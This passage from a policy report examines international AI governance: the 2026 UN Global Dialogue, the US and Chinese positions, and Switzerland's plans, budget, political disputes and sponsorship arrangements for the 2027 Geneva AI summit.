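The two days of short speeches produced no commitments, though some of the governments attending wanted more. The prime minister of Eswatini called for rules that can be audited, and Algeria's minister said that principles are not enough without mechanisms and measurable progress.

Defenders reply that the Dialogue was never meant to produce a treaty and that agreement has to start somewhere. Estonia's ambassador, one of the co-chairs, said the aim was to understand differences better and find areas of convergence. A purely consultative mandate also made it easier for the General Assembly to act without a vote. The better test will be whether governments can agree on common understandings in 2027. At a side event, Swiss official Jorge Cancio also asked for realistic expectations and small, steady steps, Richardson reports.

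Duplication is harder to defend. AI for Good, which Switzerland co-hosts with ITU, began at Palexpo on the Dialogue's second day and ran until 10 July. A forum on the information society met in the same week. The AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting on 8 July. Its members include heads of state, UN officials and the chiefs of companies such as Nvidia and Amazon. UN agencies have 508 AI tools between them, some of them duplicates, and the UN launched an online hub during the Dialogue to make them easier to find.

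The Freedom Online Coalition shared this concern and urged the Dialogue to connect existing processes instead of creating parallel ones. In an expert discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues, one participant suggested that the UN could coordinate other institutions, as a conductor does an orchestra. The Dialogue has a good claim to that role because it has a mandate from the General Assembly and is open to every member state, but other organisations do not have to follow it.

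### The United States and China

The US government rejects the idea behind the Dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in February 2026 that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. He argued that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The administration also believes that international bodies favour burdensome rules and are open to Chinese influence. It offers partners American technology to build "sovereign AI ecosystems", so they can get useful AI without waiting for worldwide agreement.

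The United States still took part in July, but only at working level. Its representative, a White House adviser, talked about spreading the use of AI and treating industry as a full partner. A month earlier, a State Department official had seen some value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). That leaves room for narrow cooperation, but CSIS argued in 2025 that meaningful global governance is difficult without the country that leads in the technology. It is also unclear from the US offer how a country that depends on American systems would influence their design.

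China takes the opposite position in public. Its industry minister told the Dialogue that the UN should be the primary channel for AI governance and that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. He also presented Chinese open-source models as a way to lower costs for others. China has warned against limiting AI governance to a "club of wealthy nations", an argument that appeals to many developing countries. CSIS notes that rules made by international consensus would also dilute US influence.

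Less than two weeks after the Dialogue, China hosted its own AI conference in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Anonymous experts quoted by Tanner and colleagues said no Western countries and few African ones had joined. China thus supports the UN forum while building a smaller one in which it has more influence.

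### What Switzerland gained as host

Besides a hall and security, which other countries could also have provided, Geneva had ITU's headquarters and AI for Good, the event to which the General Assembly attached the Dialogue's first session. AI for Good and the information society forum drew over 11,000 participants from 169 countries in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre*. In the Swiss government's *Federal Councillor Albert Rösti to open AI for Good Global Summit* (2026), officials said that holding the events together would bring companies and policymakers into one forum, but they gave AI for Good "centre stage" and the Dialogue second place.

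Switzerland promoted its own June 2027 summit to this audience. Rösti announced the date and invited delegations at the Dialogue, and said two days later at AI for Good that the summit's website and main priorities would follow that afternoon (Rösti (2026), in *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*). Few other hosts could have reached so many ministers, UN officials and companies in the same building within three days. Rösti's speech for the Freedom Online Coalition, by contrast, came from Switzerland's role as chair of that alliance, so he could have given it in New York.

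Hosting the Dialogue did not secure Geneva a lasting role in running it. For the 2027 session, coordination passes from ITU and UNESCO to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in New York. Two Swiss departments had warned in 2025 that AI governance could move toward New York.

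## The 2027 Geneva summit and the dispute over its purpose

The UN sets the terms of the Global Dialogue, but Switzerland will run the AI summit at Palexpo on 21 and 22 June 2027. As host, it chooses the theme, draws up the programme and can propose what governments should agree on. Swiss politicians disagree about how to use this freedom. Some mainly want to attract investment and limit international rules, while others want the summit to start work on a treaty against severe risks.

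### How Switzerland got the summit

During the Paris summit in February 2025, Rösti proposed Geneva as a venue, with 2026 in mind. He said a summit would help to "position Switzerland with its universities and companies", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. But India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced in Paris that his country would host the next summit, so the Swiss aimed for 2027.

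On 25 June 2025, the Federal Council backed the idea of hosting the summit. It wanted to help shape the debate on AI governance, strengthen Switzerland's position as a research and innovation hub, and highlight international law and fundamental rights, according to its *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025).

The series has no formal procedure for choosing a host, but the current host strongly influences the choice, so Switzerland had to win over India. Internal UVEK and EDA papers, released under the freedom of information law, describe its campaign. Swiss officials co-chaired working groups for the New Delhi summit and set aside 130,000 francs for the bid, including an exhibition stand there. Other countries also wanted the 2027 summit, and as of December 2025 India had not officially promised it to Switzerland.

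On 28 January 2026 the government confirmed that it intended to host the summit and said it had secured the funding, according to the Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president for 2026, announced Geneva as the next host in New Delhi on 19 February. Modi and the Brazilian president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attended the session, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

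### The government's reasons and its budget

The 2025 discussion paper gave the Federal Council a choice between hosting a summit and declining. Declining would have saved money and staff time, but UVEK and EDA warned that it would puzzle the canton of Geneva, the universities and the companies that had already offered support.

They gave five aims for a summit:

- to present Switzerland as a strong location for AI research and business
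- to act as a bridge-builder between states
- to strengthen International Geneva
- to promote AI as a public good that serves international law
- to get more Swiss companies, especially small ones, to use AI

The paper did not rank these aims, so politicians who want to attract investors and those who want international rules can both find support in it.

The departments recommended a meeting of ministers. Inviting heads of state and government would attract more attention but add several million francs in security and protocol costs. The departments thought Switzerland would gain less from a leaders' meeting than a large country with a powerful president would.

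The summit's planned budget was about 5 million francs, compared with about 43 million for the British summit and 13 million euros, excluding security, for the French one. DETEC offered 2 million, and the FDFA promised staff and services worth 1.4 million. That left a gap of about 2 million, and unless it was filled, the summit would not take place in Switzerland. By December 2025, cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society institutions had promised 2.5 million francs, 1.75 million of it in writing. These contributions would cover almost half of the budget, which was then 5.4 million.

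The cost is low partly because Geneva already has conference facilities. The departments also counted on savings from holding the summit alongside AI for Good, which they expected to run from 21 to 25 June 2027. Most of the money goes to running the event, including 1 million francs for Palexpo and 375,000 for feeding about 2,200 people. The budget for preparing the summit's substance was 85,000 francs, enough for about five working groups to meet online and once each in Geneva.

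### The plan of August 2026

On 12 August 2026 the government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Federal Council (2026) put the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs and said that sponsors' contributions would not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. It hopes for "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the summit. The announcement does not mention a treaty or the international law that the government had stressed a year earlier.

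The government also appointed the physicist Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate. She directed CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She coordinates the preparations, recruits prominent participants and is to suggest possible results. DETEC leads the work within the administration.

The agenda is still open to influence. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says that the two priorities leave room for new developments, and invites organisations to register their own preparatory events under the name "Road to Geneva". The government had received more than 80 topic proposals by December 2025. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, and the conference GenAI Zürich held an invitation-only roundtable on 1 April 2026 and collected written contributions through an open call. They submitted a report on these first consultations to the government, according to Digital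 Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026).

The Fondation pour Genève (2026) wants the summit to discuss AI in warfare, a subject the UN Global Dialogue excludes, because armies are not waiting for the international community to decide whether a machine may kill. It considers Geneva the right place because the International Committee of the Red Cross already works on autonomous weapons there. The government does not mention military AI in either of its two priorities.

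### Rösti's case for minimal rules

Rösti said in Geneva on 8 July 2026 that he supports international governance of AI if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026), a news report from the same day, describes his goal as international regulation within the leanest possible framework. This fits the government's preference for few new AI laws at home.

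Good arguments support this position. AI changes so fast that detailed rules may be out of date before they take effect. In December 2025, the two departments declined to fix the summit's topics because these would probably have become outdated within months. A short list of rules may also attract more states than a long one. A small exporting country has an interest in common rules because its companies would otherwise have to satisfy a different set in every market.

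At a forum in Bern on 15 September, Rösti said the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland "offers the best basis for investing in AI projects", according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). In his reading of the theme, companies and researchers mainly supply the innovation, and governments work on the trust. He acknowledged that countries acting alone cannot answer many of the open questions about regulation. Netzwoche put that part of the speech under the heading "AI codex from Switzerland", which suggests a code of conduct more than a treaty.

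Parmelin had set a different emphasis in New Delhi, where he said the Geneva summit would focus on AI and international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few big powers would not control the technology's future. He also named the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, as a partner for Geneva.

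The two positions are compatible in principle, since a few rules can still be global and binding, but they would lead to different summits. Under Parmelin's approach, Swiss diplomats would spend the coming months persuading smaller states to support a common text, while Rösti's main aim requires investors, companies and a good exhibition. Parmelin cannot overrule Rösti, whose department leads the preparations. The August 2026 plan is closer to Rösti's position.

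### Two motions in parliament

Members of parliament have tried to change these priorities with two separate proposals:

| | De Ventura's motion | Cross-party motion |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories | Members of all parliamentary groups |
| Demand | A process towards a binding treaty on severe risks | Minimum standards for the risks of the most capable models, with Switzerland in the lead |
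| Federal Council | Opposes it but partly shares the concern | Supports it, according to Gerhard Andrey |

De Ventura filed her motion in the autumn session of 2026. She wants the government to use the summit to start an international process that leads to an agreement that is as ambitious as possible and binding under international law. The government opposed the motion in November, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

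The cross-party initiative became public in early October. According to Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026), its supporters wanted to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) links to a report that describes their demand as minimum standards for the most capable models. Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, parliament's larger chamber, says they also asked for the necessary funding. He writes that the government hesitated at first but now recommends the motion and speaks more ambitiously about the summit in public.

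Both motions concern severe risks from the most capable systems. They differ mainly in legal form, because states can agree on minimum standards without a treaty. The government can therefore support the cross-party motion and still stand by Rösti's call for minimal rules. Whatever the government recommends, a motion binds it only if both chambers adopt it.

Companies also want to be heard in parliament. About 30 of its 246 members have formed a group on AI, which the software company Salesforce and the user association SwissAI support. The group's president, Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party, wants good conditions for innovation and "clear guardrails where they are necessary", Inside IT reports.

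### The case for binding rules

Supporters of a treaty argue that the most dangerous systems create risks no country can contain within its borders. A company that spends months on safety tests may lose customers to one that does not, and governments similarly fear falling behind. A binding agreement would put the same duties on all competitors in the states that join. A treaty limited to severe risks would leave most uses of AI alone, so it could meet Rösti's wish for lean rules.

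Support for stricter control goes beyond Switzerland. Reich's *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* (2026) reports that 22 heads of state and government called for closer international oversight of especially capable AI systems in September 2026, though critics warned that their three-point plan was a sham solution. Euronews' *Machtkampf um die KI* (2026) described the debate around the UN General Assembly that month as a power struggle between the United States, Europe and China.

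Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, argues that AI systems are becoming more powerful within weeks and months, so decisive progress has to come at the Geneva summit rather than a later one. He wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, as already exists for nuclear energy, dangerous chemicals and large banks. He also wants standards and the capacity to test AI systems, because developers still largely check their own models. He argues that innovation depends on trust, since hospitals, power grids and public offices will use only systems they can rely on.

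He offers three Swiss models for this:

The Spiez Laboratory is Switzerland's federal laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and other countries rely on its analyses. Andrey wants the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity to play the same role for AI by testing it independently and producing internationally recognised findings. No frontier developer is Swiss, so the institute could test frontier models only if foreign companies gave it access voluntarily or foreign governments required them to. Andrey does not explain how it would get this access.

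**A "Basel" for AI.** Since the 1970s, central banks and supervisors have met in Basel to agree on standards for banks, such as how much capital they must hold to absorb losses. Andrey wants Geneva to become the place where states negotiate comparable rules for the greatest AI risks. Member countries write the Basel standards into their own laws rather than signing a treaty, which makes the standards stronger than a declaration and easier to revise than a convention. But the standards depend on each country's cooperation, and the United States missed the January 2023 start date for the last part of Basel III. Banking supervisors already had legal powers over banks when they began to coordinate, while many governments have no comparable authority over AI developers.

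In a decentralised "CERN for AI", countries would develop AI together as physicists do at CERN, but at several sites. Switzerland would contribute the open language model Apertus and the Alps supercomputer, which ICAIN already shares on a small scale. The project would give public researchers more independence from companies. But it would not restrain AI developed by others, so it could complement rules on severe risks but not replace them.

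The first two models lie between a voluntary pledge and a treaty, which may help explain why members of every parliamentary group can support the general direction.

### Starting treaty talks in two days

Governments cannot negotiate a treaty in two days, but they could start the process, which is all de Ventura asks. Canada set a precedent in October 1996, when it closed a three-day conference on landmines by inviting governments to return about a year later and sign a ban. They did so in December 1997, after negotiations in several other cities.

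Canada had years of campaigning to build on and the simple aim of banning one type of weapon. Negotiators on AI would first have to agree which systems are dangerous enough to be covered, how to measure the danger and who may inspect a company's models. The UVEK and EDA papers provide for working groups to produce concrete results, such as declarations or agreements, before the summit. With the planned budget, those groups might prepare a negotiating mandate, but probably not the text of a treaty.

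Someone would also have to carry on any mandate after the summit. The summit series has no secretariat, and the United Arab Emirates takes over after Geneva, so Switzerland would have to run the talks itself, find a group of states to run them or hand them to an existing organisation. This is a strong practical objection to de Ventura's plan, though supporters of voluntary initiatives face the same problem if they want lasting results.

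### Would the United States and China stay away?

The last two summits suggest that a modest text does not guarantee American support. In Paris, about 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The US vice-president, JD Vance, promised in his speech there that his government would defend American leadership in AI. The British government objected that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

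In New Delhi, the United States and China joined more than 80 countries in endorsing the final declaration. It called for secure and trustworthy AI and listed voluntary initiatives, but contained no binding commitments. Although the United States rejected global governance of AI, it was evidently willing to endorse general principles as long as they were not binding.

Under its current policy, the United States would probably refuse to negotiate a treaty, but it could still attend the summit, as it attended the UN Global Dialogue. Switzerland could seek a general declaration from everyone present and let willing states begin treaty talks separately.

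An AI treaty without the great powers would achieve much less than the landmine ban did. The United States, China and Russia never joined that ban, but it still stopped other countries from laying mines. AI computing power is concentrated in the United States and China, so other states could bar unsafe models from their markets but could not directly control how American and Chinese companies train them. China signed in Paris and supports UN governance, but neither shows that it would accept inspections.

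### How well voluntary pledges work

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish, before the Paris summit, how they would assess severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they had set themselves. Several companies published such policies, but others missed the deadline and faced no penalty.

The pledge had some effect, since outsiders can now compare the published policies with what a company does. But each company sets its own limits and can change them, and developers mostly judge their own compliance. Independent testing, as Andrey proposes, would help with the problem of self-assessment, but not if a company changed its policy or withdrew from the scheme.

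Binding rules take years, as Switzerland's delay in ratifying the Council of Europe convention illustrates. AI systems improve within months, so governments would need some voluntary measures while they negotiate, whether or not they support a treaty.

### Courting investors as a neutral host

Every host of the summit series has promoted its own country to some extent, and France did so openly in Paris. A host can have its own interests and still mediate. Switzerland has an advantage over the United States, China and France because it has no frontier AI company to protect.

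Switzerland seeks investment in its AI projects, but the companies most able to provide it include some that a treaty on severe risks would restrict. If Switzerland's main aim is to attract these companies, other governments may doubt that it will press for rules the companies dislike or give their critics an equal hearing.

Sponsorship makes this problem more concrete. Under the government's offer to sponsors, part of the UVEK and EDA papers, a "gold" partner pays at least 250,000 francs and receives a place on a panel in the official programme at Palexpo and two seats at a dinner for senior guests. No tickets to the core summit are for sale, so everyone else needs an invitation. In August the government promised that sponsors would not influence the official agenda. A panel seat doesn't give a company control of the agenda, but it lets the company address ministers because it has paid.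 To keep the spirit of its promise, the government could drop this benefit or choose all speakers by the same criteria. Outsiders will be able to check whether it does, because the sponsors' names are to appear on the summit's website.
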